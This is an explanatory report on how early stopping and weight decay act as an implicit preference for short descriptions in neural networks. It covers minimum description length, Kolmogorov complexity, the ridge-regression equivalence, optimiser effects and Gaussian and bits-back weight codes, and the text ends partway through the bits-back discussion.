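# Early stopping and weight decay as an implicit Occam's razor for neural networks

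## What does compression have to do with choosing a simple network?

Early stopping and weight decay are two standard ways to keep a neural network from overfitting. A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image into a prediction, for example a probability for each possible label. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each one a little to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the training examples. Practitioners usually also compute the loss on validation data, which are examples held back from training. At first both losses tend to fall. Later the training loss may keep falling while the validation loss levels off or rises, because the network has begun to overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of its training examples.

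Early stopping ends training when the validation loss stops improving, even though the training loss could still go lower. Course notes from Duke University describe a variant based on the share of validation examples that the network gets wrong.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves that under plain gradient descent this takes the same steps as adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights (an L2 penalty) to the loss. The two methods differ under optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each weight.

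Early stopping and weight decay can be interpreted as a preference for short descriptions, although neither is defined in terms of description length. The argument for this interpretation starts from the result in information theory that a good predictor of some data is also a good compressor of it.

### Loss as a count of bits

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of 100 images, each "cat" or "dog", to a receiver who already has the images. Without a predictor, this takes one bit per label, or 100 bits. If both have the same predictor, they can use short codewords for labels with high predicted probability and longer ones for the rest. The ideal codeword length for a label with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/8 takes three.

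The formula follows from a limit on how many codewords can be short. Codewords follow one another without gaps, so no codeword may be the beginning of another, and a codeword of L bits therefore takes a share 2^−L of all possible messages. These shares, like probabilities, cannot add up to more than one. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) builds the whole subject on this correspondence, in which every probability distribution yields a code and every such code yields a distribution.

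Most probabilities give fractional code lengths, and rounding each codeword up to a whole number of bits would waste space. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the entire sequence as one number. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each label in turn, narrows it to a slice whose share of the current interval equals that label's probability. The final width is the product of all the probabilities, and specifying a number inside the final interval takes about −log₂ of that width in bits, plus a bit or two for the whole message.

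A good predictor gives the true label probability 0.95 on 96 of the 100 images and 0.05 on the other four. Encoding the labels then takes 0.074 bits for each of the 96 and 4.32 bits for each of the four, about 24 bits in total. A poor but equally confident predictor is right on only 60 images, and its 40 mistakes bring the total to about 177 bits, more than the 100 bits needed without a predictor.

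This total is the log-loss, or cross-entropy, that practitioners minimise when they train a classifier. (Software normally uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) Blier and Ollivier (2018) explain in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that lowering the training loss is therefore the same as shortening the code for the training labels, provided the receiver already has the trained model.

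### Paying for the model

The receiver does not have the trained model, because training it required the labels. The sender can therefore use a two-part code, which describes the model first and then uses it to encode the data. The total length is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, or hypothesis, H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given H. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description.

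Grünwald uses a counting argument to explain why a short description is a sign of learning rather than an artifact of how the data are encoded. There are 2^n binary sequences of length n but far fewer short descriptions, so whatever code the two parties fix in advance, at most a fraction 2^−k of the sequences can shrink by more than k bits. For example, a sequence of fair coin tosses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shrinking by more than 20 bits. A large saving is therefore good evidence of regularity in the data, provided the code was chosen before anyone saw them.

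The same argument applies to memorisation. Image networks can reach 100% training accuracy on random labels, and at that point the data part of the code is close to zero. But random labels are incompressible, as Blier and Ollivier point out, so the total code length cannot have fallen, and the bits that encoded the labels must now be in the weights.

As a toy example of this trade-off, suppose someone wants to send the heights of 12 points on a graph, to a fixed precision, to a receiver who knows their horizontal positions. A straight line has two coefficients and a degree-9 polynomial has ten, and each coefficient takes 8 bits. The line misses the points by enough that each correction takes 5 bits, while the polynomial passes close to all of them and needs only 3 bits per point. The table gives the totals, along with two possible outcomes for 100 points (all the numbers are invented).

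| Data | Curve | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | Line | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| 12 points | Degree 9 | 80 | 36 | 116 |
| 100 points, trend really bends | Line | 16 | 500 | 516 |
| 100 points, trend really bends | Degree 9 | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| 100 points, trend is straight | Line | 16 | 500 | 516 |
| 100 points, trend is straight | Degree 9 | 80 | 495 | 575 |

On 12 points, the polynomial saves 24 bits in describing the data but needs 64 extra bits to describe the model, so the line gives the shorter total description. If the bends are real, the polynomial keeps saving 2 bits per point as data arrive, and its total becomes shorter than the line's after 32 points. If the polynomial only fit noise, the saving mostly disappears on the larger sample and the line's total stays shorter.

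*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes learning in general as compression. Describing the model takes a fixed number of bits, while the extra bits needed to encode the data with a less predictive model grow in proportion to the number of examples. The best choice therefore moves from simple models to more predictive ones as the dataset grows. The simple choice need not be the sensible one. In the paper's example, a classifier of land and water birds looks at the background instead of the bird, because the background takes fewer bits to describe and is predictive enough on a small sample.

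Eight bits per coefficient was an arbitrary choice, and the choice affects the total description length. Stating a coefficient more precisely than the data can determine it wastes bits. In one of Grünwald's worked examples, encoding k parameters at the efficient precision for n observations takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits, plus a constant.

Sending a neural network's weights uncompressed can take far more bits than the network could save in encoding the labels. Blier and Ollivier consider a network with one million weights, each stored in the usual 32 bits. Sending it takes 32 million bits, whereas the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, take only 166,000 bits with no model. Pruning and rounding the weights helps, but not enough. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the compressed network that Blier and Ollivier cite still needs more than 400,000 bits,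 about twice as many as the raw labels.

That is a verdict on the encoding, though, and not yet on the network. One model can have many descriptions, and a good model in the MDL sense needs only one that is short. (A sequential code, which encodes each example with a model trained on the earlier ones, avoids sending the weights altogether.)

### The shortest program

Any program that produces a model can serve as a description of it. The length of the shortest such program is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Grünwald illustrates this with two strings of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The other records coin tosses, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself.

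Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, use K to set two learners side by side. Write p for a model and D for the training data. The maximum-likelihood learner, which is ordinary training with nothing added, chooses the model that minimises

−log₂ p(D).

The ideal Occam learner minimises

K(p) − log₂ p(D).

The second expression is a two-part code that uses as few bits as possible to describe the model. In the toy case, the maximum-likelihood learner always chooses the degree-9 polynomial because it encodes the data in fewer bits. A learner that also counts the bits needed to describe the model chooses that polynomial only when its bends reflect real structure in the data.

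Nobody can build the ideal learner, because no program computes K. Running every program up to a certain length and keeping the shortest one that prints the target fails, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which. A short proof by contradiction, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) traces to Berry's paradox about "the smallest number not definable in under so many words", shows that every other method must fail too. Suppose a routine could compute K. Then a program could go through all strings in order, apply the routine to each, and print the first whose complexity is at least some number n. The program consists of the routine, whose size is fixed, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large enough n, the program is far shorter than n bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than n bits can print.

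K can still be approximated from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs all the candidate programs for a limited time, records the shortest that has printed the target so far, then repeats with more time. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K, but no general test can determine when it has done so. Any working compressor thus gives an upper bound on K, but no computable procedure gives lower bounds that converge to it. Even with an oracle for K, the learner would face a hard search, as Elmoznino and colleagues note. Program length comes in whole bits, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

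K also depends on the programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for two-part codes, showing that some of them compress every dataset as well as any other does, up to a constant. Elmoznino and colleagues think concerns about this dependence are often exaggerated, provided the language has no built-in command for the object. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, are more concerned, since one can always replace an encoding that makes a given hypothesis short with another that makes it long. The objection seems strongest for small samples. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters against a billion bits of data, but it can easily determine which of two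 models is chosen when there are only a few hundred examples.

### Stand-ins for the missing term

If we can't compute K(p), something else has to limit complexity. Elmoznino and colleagues propose that common regularisers, including the L2 penalty, already do this by acting as rough, indirect penalties on K(p). This report examines that claim for both early stopping and weight decay.

Under plain gradient descent, training with weight decay minimises the loss plus λ times the sum of squared weights, so this penalty replaces K(p). The ideal objective has no λ because both of its terms are in bits, and a bit of model counts the same as a bit of data. Squared weights are not measured in bits, so somebody has to choose λ to set how much they count against the loss. A Gaussian code for the weights is one way to give λ a meaning. Early stopping adds no term to the loss. If it favours short descriptions,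 it does so by limiting which solutions training has time to reach.

The claim requires only that, among networks that fit the data about equally well, the ones the regulariser favours tend to have shorter descriptions. The stand-in can therefore be useful without equalling K(p).

It is easy to misjudge whether early stopping and weight decay favor simple networks, because researchers use "simple" for a model with a short description, a network with small weights and a function with a smooth graph. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A one-line program can draw a checkerboard, although the pattern is about as jagged as a function can be. A gently rolling curve through a thousand randomly chosen heights is smooth, but its description must include all thousand heights. The size of the weights can also change while the function stays the same. In a network of ReLU units,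 which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, one can multiply the weights and bias entering a unit by ten and divide the weights leaving it by ten without changing the function the network computes. If one incoming weight and one outgoing weight were both 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to just over 100.

These properties are linked, but only under certain conditions. Savarese and colleagues, in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019), study ReLU networks with a single input and one infinitely wide hidden layer. In these networks, penalising the weights amounts to penalising the total change in slope along the curve, which is one reasonable measure of roughness. Joining the data points with straight segments achieves the minimum, and so do some curves that bend more gradually. Small weights therefore mean a kind of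 smoothness in this setting, but the result is not about program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects small weights to short programs, but only for an idealised network that runs in a loop with weights of fixed precision, and only for the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute a given function.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that researchers start from a property such as low norm, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity, call it simplicity, and then invoke Occam's razor to justify preferring it. Classical learning theory ties good prediction to the size of a model class, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties it in the same way to any of these properties of an individual model. Their objection means that a smaller norm or a smoother curve cannot be assumed to be a shorter description without further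 argument, though it does not refute the compression reading of weight decay or early stopping.

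## How does stopping training early keep the solution simple?

Early stopping favours simple solutions only if training reaches them before complex ones. A short calculation establishes this order for linear regression and shows how closely early stopping resembles weight decay. In neural networks, the order depends on the optimiser and the data.

### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. In data on houses, for example, floor area and number of rooms rise together, so houses differ a lot in overall size (a strong direction) but only a little in how many rooms they have for their area (a weak one). These directions are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n, where X is the table of inputs for n examples, and the eigenvalue s of each direction measures how much the inputs vary along it.

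The squared-error loss splits into a separate term for each direction. Apart from a constant, the term is ½s(b − b\*)², where b is the weight along that direction and b\* is the value that fits the training data best. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, changes b at a speed equal to the downhill slope:

db/dt = s(b\* − b).

The gap between b and b\* therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. Starting from b = 0, the weight at time t is

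b(t) = (1 − e^(−ts)) b\*,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, minimises ½s(b − b\*)² + ½λb² instead. At the minimum the slope is zero, so s(b − b\*) + λb = 0 and

b = s/(s + λ) · b\*.

Both methods fit nearly all of b\* in strong directions and very little of it in weak ones. If λ = 1/t, the fraction each method fits depends only on ts, since ridge's fraction, s/(s + λ), becomes ts/(1 + ts). Both fractions are close to ts when ts is small and close to 1 when it is large. In between, early stopping fits up to 1.30 times as much as ridge, with the largest ratio near ts = 1.8.

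The table shows this for four directions at t = 1. The last column gives the ridge penalty that would produce exactly the same fit in each direction as stopping at that time.

| Eigenvalue s | Fraction fitted, stopping at t = 1 | Fraction fitted, ridge with λ = 1 | Penalty equivalent to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
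| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| Sum | 1.74 | 1.51 | |

The sum of the fractions is the number of effective parameters. The model has four weights, but the stopped solution has 1.74 effective parameters and the ridge solution has 1.51. Training ten times longer raises the stopped solution's count to 2.73.

Stopping early leaves out the directions that the data determine least precisely. The noise in b\* has variance σ²/(ns), where σ² is the noise variance of a single observation, so the variance is a thousand times larger for s = 0.01 than for s = 10. Leaving out a weak direction therefore mostly removes noise, unless the true relationship lies along that direction.

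### How close stopping comes to ridge

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) proves that gradient flow stopped at any time t has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. Risk here means the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights, which comes from signal left unfitted and noise fitted by mistake. Early stopping leaves a fraction e^(−ts) of the signal unfitted, never more than the 1/(1 + ts) that ridge leaves. It fits at most 1.2985 times as much noise, and because risk is a squared distance, that factor is squared to give 1.69.

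The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the noise is uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance for every example, but it assumes nothing about the inputs. For predictions on new inputs, the proof works only on average over true weights that favour no direction. Ali and colleagues do not know whether the bound holds for each fixed set of weights. Under the same averaging, with each method at its best setting, the risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. It cannot be lower because ridge is the optimal estimator here. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the lowest risks of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

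Averaging over all directions hides problems on which ridge does much worse. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on individual problems and proves that gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, while even optimally tuned ridge can be polynomially worse than gradient descent. A likely reason appears in the table, where ridge leaves 9% of the strongest direction unfitted, against 0.005% for stopping. Fitting that direction better with ridge requires a lower λ, which lets in noise from all the weak directions.

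Stopping early is therefore equivalent to applying a separate L2 penalty to each direction, which a single L2 penalty only approximates. The penalty for each direction is s/(e^(ts) − 1), which is almost zero for strong directions and close to 1/t for weak ones. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extend this equivalence to learning rates that change during training.

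The equivalence also lets us interpret early stopping in linear regression as compression. Ali and colleagues note that the stopped solution is the Bayes estimate under a Gaussian prior on the weights that is wide along strong directions and narrow along weak ones. This prior depends only on the inputs, the noise level and the stopping time, so a receiver who has the inputs could use the corresponding code for the weights. If the noise is Gaussian and the sender rounds every weight to the same fine precision, the stopped solution minimises the total length of a two-part code, up to rounding. This result holds for one particular code and only for linear regression.

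### Classification, and when stopping does not help

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into the probability of a label. When it has more weights than training examples, some setting of the weights typically classifies every example correctly, including the mislabelled ones. Scaling up all those weights then always lowers the training loss, so gradient descent increases them without limit and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1.

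Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the loss on new data grows to infinity if training never stops. The model gives some true labels a probability close to zero, so encoding those labels takes ever more bits. With a well-chosen stopping time, the loss approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. For one class of problems, a stopped model needs only polynomially many examples to classify almost as well as possible, while any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many. The proofs assume Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model with noise. The stopping time also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the results show how well early stopping can work but don't provide a usable rule for when to stop.

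The link to the L2 penalty is looser here than in linear regression. For any smooth convex loss, the stopped and penalised solutions at λ = 1/t differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. As training continues, the distance between them can shrink to zero or grow without limit. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset of two points on which it grows without limit, whatever λ one chooses at each moment.

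Stopping early does not always help, even in linear regression. Sonthalia and colleagues average the risk over true weights that favour no direction. The best ridge penalty is then λ\* = τ²/(nσ²), where τ² is now the noise variance and σ² the variance of the true weights. If the loss already includes a penalty of at least λ\*, stopping early never lowers the risk. With a smaller penalty, it can. They checked this on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with artificial targets. At half the best penalty, stopping early still helped, though less than with no penalty. At 1.5 times the best penalty, the risk fell throughout training. Without noise, λ\* is zero, and stopping early only leaves signal unfitted.

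A learning rate that shrinks fast enough also effectively stops training, because the total training time t stays finite however many steps the optimiser takes. In the MNIST experiment, early stopping brought no benefit when the learning rate shrank exponentially.

Each direction also has its own best stopping time, about ln(1 + s/λ\*)/s. With λ\* = 0.01, the best times for the four directions in the table are about 0.7, 4.6, 24 and 69, so any single stopping time is a compromise between them.

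### From a stopping point to a decay coefficient

If early stopping and weight decay have roughly the same effect, one can use a short, early-stopped run to set the strength of weight decay. *A Simple Method for Estimating the Weight Decay Parameter* (Rögnvaldsson, 1996) proposes a way to do this. At the minimum of the training loss plus λ times the penalty, the loss gradient and λ times the penalty gradient cancel, so λ equals the size of the loss gradient divided by the size of the penalty gradient. Finding that minimum requires knowing λ, so Rögnvaldsson computes the ratio at the early stopping point instead.

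In the linear example, the formula gives a kind of average of the unequal penalties in the table's last column. If b\* is 1 in all four directions, it gives about 0.32 at t = 1, whereas the rule λ = 1/t gives 1.

Rögnvaldsson tried the method on small networks in 20 set-ups, including sunspot numbers, the flow of two Icelandic rivers and the pressure in an engine. The method's estimates of λ had a correlation of 0.56 with the values that gave the lowest test error when two outliers were excluded, and 0.34 when they were included. A full search over values of λ had correlations of 0.74 and 0.53, but the method was roughly 25 times faster than a realistic search.

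The stopping point looks like a reasonable place to begin a search for λ, but Rögnvaldsson's view that it is essentially as good as the search seems too strong. The squared error of the estimates was still 75% of the error from always guessing the average of the reference values. Rögnvaldsson also found that a fixed λ of about 0.002 worked surprisingly well across these problems.

### What networks learn first

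The linear calculation does not apply directly to neural networks, because the directions and their eigenvalues change as the weights change. *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks* (Dodier, 1995) points out that the result of stopping depends on the starting weights and the whole path the weights take from there, so a theory that describes only the neighbourhood of the final solution is not enough.

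Experiments confirm that early stopping and L2 penalties can behave differently in neural networks. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) trained a five-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted in *Regularization-wise double descent*. Test performance peaked at two quite different strengths of the L2 penalty, but there was no second peak with early stopping.

The order of learning may carry over. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), tested this on NETtalk, a task of pronouncing English text. They trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units and saved each one at its best point. Then they trained a network with 800 hidden units and, as it trained, repeatedly compared its predictions with those of the saved networks. It first came closest to the 10-unit network, then to the 25-unit one, and so on. Stopping it early therefore gave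 a model much like a smaller network.

In Caruana and colleagues' explanation, training starts with small weights and needs many updates to produce the large weights that allow more complex functions. The optimiser also mattered. On a toy curve with a smooth half and a wiggly half, ordinary gradient descent fitted both halves well, while conjugate gradient, a faster method, reached a lower training error but overfitted the smooth half.

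Later research found similar patterns with other measures of simplicity. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned early in training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews evidence that networks often learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. (This is an order over training time, unlike the shift with growing datasets that Marty and colleagues describe.)

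The clearest account of the mechanism comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. A two-layer network of this kind computes the product of two weight matrices. One can write that product as a sum of simple components, each with a strength called its singular value, and the number of components is the rank of the matrix. Under idealised assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the strength θ of each component follows

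dθ/dt = θ(a − θ),

where a is the strength of that component in the data. Because growth is proportional to θ itself, a component that starts out tiny stays tiny for a long time and then rises quickly. Suppose three components have target strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 and all start at 0.001. They reach half their targets at times of about 0.9, 6.9 and 46. At time 3 the first is complete, the second has reached 2% of its target and the third has barely moved.

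A network stopped at that point is very close to a rank-one matrix. Here simplicity does mean a shorter description, since a 100 × 100 rank-one matrix takes about 200 numbers to write down instead of 10,000.

### An optimiser that changes the order

Stopping early favours simple solutions only if the network learns simple structure first. Researchers can test how much this condition matters by using the optimiser Muon, which adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all its singular values are roughly equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that this adjustment speeds up training and that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 adopted Muon.

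In a simplified version of Muon that computes each update from the whole training set, the strength θ of every component grows as dθ/dt = √θ until it reaches its target. The three components above reach their targets at times of about 6.3, 1.9 and 0.6, so the weakest reaches its target first. If training stops at time 1, the strengths are 0.28, 0.28 and 0.1, and the matrix has rank three. Stopping early therefore no longer keeps out the weakest component if it is noise. Time units are not comparable between the two optimisers.

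Dragutinović and colleagues looked for this difference in a small image network. They added to each MNIST digit one bright pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested the network on digits without the pixel. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of examples, relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. When each network was best at reading plain digits, the Muon-trained one already depended noticeably on the pixel. A brighter pixel reversed the result, because it became the dominant feature and SGD learned it first. The order of learning thus follows the strength of the features in the data, and the strongest feature may not be the one that generalises.

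A second experiment used seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple task. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the network learned one shared solution that also worked on the other 35. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 combinations perfectly but failed on the rest. Its shared layer also had a much higher effective rank, a measure of how many components matter. Both networks trained to convergence, so the order of learning can affect the solution even when training isn't stopped early.

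In practice, Muon uses small batches, which seem to restore some of the usual order. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows in a simplified model that the noise of small batches makes the average Muon update roughly proportional to the gradient again, so the model learns stronger components faster. The paper's experiments fit this prediction, but the effect varies a lot in size. In an image model, the effective rank of one part of the attention mechanism rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, a fourfold larger batch at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Jacobs and Burkholz measured these ranks at the end of training, so they are only indirect evidence about stopping early.

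### Deciding when to stop

The simplest validation rule stops training as soon as the validation loss rises. Practical versions wait longer and have two settings. Patience is the number of consecutive checks without improvement before training stops. The minimum improvement is how far the loss must fall below its previous best to count as an improvement. Whenever the loss improves by enough, the program saves the weights and resets the count. When the count reaches the patience setting, the program stops training and returns the last saved weights.

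Suppose the validation loss after each pass through the training data is 0.90, 0.70, 0.62, 0.60, 0.605, 0.61, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.595 (invented numbers). With a patience of two and no minimum improvement, training stops after the sixth pass, and the program returns the weights from the fourth. A patience of three lets training reach the lower loss at the seventh pass. If the loss must also fall by at least 0.03 to count as an improvement, the drop from 0.62 to 0.60 does not qualify, and the program returns the weights from the third pass. These settings therefore affect how complex the final model is.

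A small validation set makes the stopping point noisy. Dodier simulated this for a linear model with 20 training examples, drawing 1,000 validation sets of 20 examples each. The simplest rule stopped training partway for 701 of them. For 288, the validation error rose immediately, so training never started, and for 11 it never rose. The most probable stopping point was the same as with unlimited validation data, but individual stopping points varied widely around it. Patience helps with brief fluctuations during a run, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative validation set.

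A harder problem is epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. A patience rule usually ends training during the rise. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) notes that the effect becomes more pronounced as the share of wrong labels grows, and in an experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) it disappeared when the training labels were clean.

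One explanation is that different directions have different stopping times. Each direction has its own U-shaped curve of error against time, and Yilmaz and Heckel describe how the sum of several such curves can have two dips. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports a compatible result in deep networks trained on noisy labels. Late in training, most of the examples the network newly fits are correctly labelled but hard, and learning them lowers test error again. If so, a rule that stops training when error first rises avoids fitting the wrong labels but misses some real structure.

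Whether it is worth stopping before the second descent varies. In the experiments in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025), the second descent did not end below the first, so stopping at the first minimum lost nothing. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) suggests that with a large enough network and dataset, one can train for as long as the computing budget allows, though it still describes early stopping as useful.

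The patience period can also end before a network generalises. In grokking, discussed in a later section, the validation loss improves only long after the network has fitted its training data. The stopping rule uses only recent changes in validation loss, so it cannot distinguish a network that has finished learning from one whose next component has not yet started to grow.

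## How does weight decay make a network cheaper to describe?

Early stopping limits how long training lasts, whereas weight decay changes every step of it. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, plain gradient descent updates each weight w as

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss L with respect to w. The equivalent L2 penalty is ½λw², whose slope is λw. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a weight with no influence on the loss halves about every 14,000 steps. A weight that matters settles where the slope of the loss balances λw.

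Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explained why this helps in a linear network. With more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The data don't constrain the weight vector in some directions, so gradient descent leaves its components in those directions at their random starting values. Even a very small decay removes these components and leaves the smallest vector that fits. For nonlinear networks, Krogh and Hertz had only a local argument, but they suggested that the smallest solution is, loosely speaking, the least complex, "the one that Ockham would probably have chosen". They also tested a network of about 8,400 weights on NETtalk, where decay clearly lowered the squared error on new words and had a smaller effect on the share of wrong phonemes.

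### A Gaussian code for the weights

Whether a small weight is cheap to describe depends on the code. Suppose the sender rounds each weight to a multiple of δ, and both parties assume that weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If δ is much smaller than σ, the probability of a rounded value is roughly the height of the Gaussian curve times δ:

p(w) ≈ δ/(σ√(2π)) · e^(−w²/(2σ²)).

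Taking −log₂ of this gives the cost of sending the weight:

log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + w²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

Only the second term depends on w, and it is proportional to w². Minimising the bits for the data plus the bits for the weights is therefore the same as training with an L2 penalty. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) presented weight decay this way, as a crude form of MDL.

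The code also gives λ a meaning. If L is the average log-loss over n examples, in natural-log units, then λ = 1/(nσ²). With 50,000 training images, λ = 0.0005 corresponds to a code with σ = 0.2. For squared error with noise variance τ², the formula becomes λ = τ²/(nσ²). When the code's σ² matches the true variance of the weights, this is the best ridge penalty from the previous section. In practice nobody knows that variance, and Hinton and van Camp recommend using validation data to choose the ratio of the two variances.

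### Why small weights can still be expensive

With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the first term of the code is about 8 bits for every weight. The second is 0.7 bits for a weight of 0.1 and 6.5 bits for a weight of 0.3. An L2 penalty reduces only the second term. Even if decay shrank a million weights to zero, sending them at this precision would still take about 8 million bits, far more than sending the CIFAR-10 labels without a model.

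The sender and receiver could agree on a narrower Gaussian to suit smaller weights. Halving σ along with all the weights saves one bit per weight. But if the smaller weights must be specified twice as precisely, δ must halve too, which cancels the saving.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy, Well and colleagues found that an L2 penalty did little to reduce the precision of a network's weights. Their code writes each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234 (1117/50,000). They took tiny networks that already solved a task perfectly with simple weights and trained them further by gradient descent. In one task, the network predicts strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The weights took about 274 bits at the start, 5,524 after training with no penalty and 5,610 after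 training with an L2 penalty. On two other tasks, the penalty changed the number of bits by less than 1%. They tried only one penalty strength in this experiment, but gradient descent changes weights by arbitrary small amounts whatever the penalty, so another strength seems unlikely to have restored the simple fractions.

A network also becomes cheaper to describe if it has fewer weights. In 1990 Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, estimated the length of the description as roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, and designed a penalty to reduce the number. It charges each weight

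(w/w₀)² / (1 + (w/w₀)²),

which is close to zero for weights much smaller than w₀ and close to one for weights much larger, so the sum approximately counts the large weights. Weight decay, which Weigend and colleagues credit to Hinton and Le Cun in 1987, is the special case in which w₀ is very large.

Weight decay and weight-elimination can favour opposite solutions. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and their weights must add up to 2. Two weights of 1 have a sum of squares of 2, whereas weights of 2 and 0 have a sum of squares of 4, so weight decay favours using both connections. Under weight-elimination with w₀ = 1, the penalty is 1 for the equal weights and 0.8 for the single large one, so it favours removing a connection. In a network that forecast exchange rates, weight-elimination left only one or two of the five hidden units. Weigend and colleagues also prevented overfitting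 by adding noise to the inputs, which they interpreted as saving bits through less precise weights.

In networks with several layers, however, weight decay can itself remove components. In the two-layer linear network from the previous section, each component's strength θ is the product of a number u in the first layer and a number v in the second. For a given θ, the penalty ½λ(u² + v²) is smallest when u and v are equal, where it is λθ. The penalty on each component is therefore proportional to its strength rather than its square. Minimising ½(a − θ)² + λθ, where a is the component's strength in the data, gives θ = a − λ, or zero if a is below λ. With λ = 0.2, strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 become 9.8, 0.8 and exactly 0. A 100 × 100 matrix made of these components drops from rank three to rank two, so it takes about 400 numbers to describe instead of 600. At 8 bits per number, that saves 1,600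 bits without any change in precision.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same tendency in larger nonlinear networks, including transformers. Stronger decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices, and moderate decay could improve performance. Networks trained with very strong decay still generalised at a much lower rank, but too much decay made the weights collapse towards zero.

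### Noisy weights and getting bits back

Hinton and van Camp call using the same precision for every weight "a terrible waste of bits", because a network's predictions may hardly depend on the exact values of many of its weights. In their method, training produces a Gaussian distribution Q for each weight, with its own mean and width, instead of a single value. The loss is averaged over weights drawn at random from these distributions, so a wide distribution raises the loss if the predictions are sensitive to that weight's exact value.

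Bits-back coding can recover most of the extra bits needed to send a random weight instead of a fixed one. The sender and receiver first agree on a common Gaussian P for all the weights. The sender then draws a value from Q using random bits, which can come from another message the sender wants to deliver, such as a compressed file. The sender encodes this value to a fine precision under P and sends it with the corrections to the network's predictions. The receiver now knows all the correct outputs and can run the same training procedure to get the same Q. From Q and the drawn value, the receiver can work out which random bits were used, so that part of the other message doesn't have to be sent separately.

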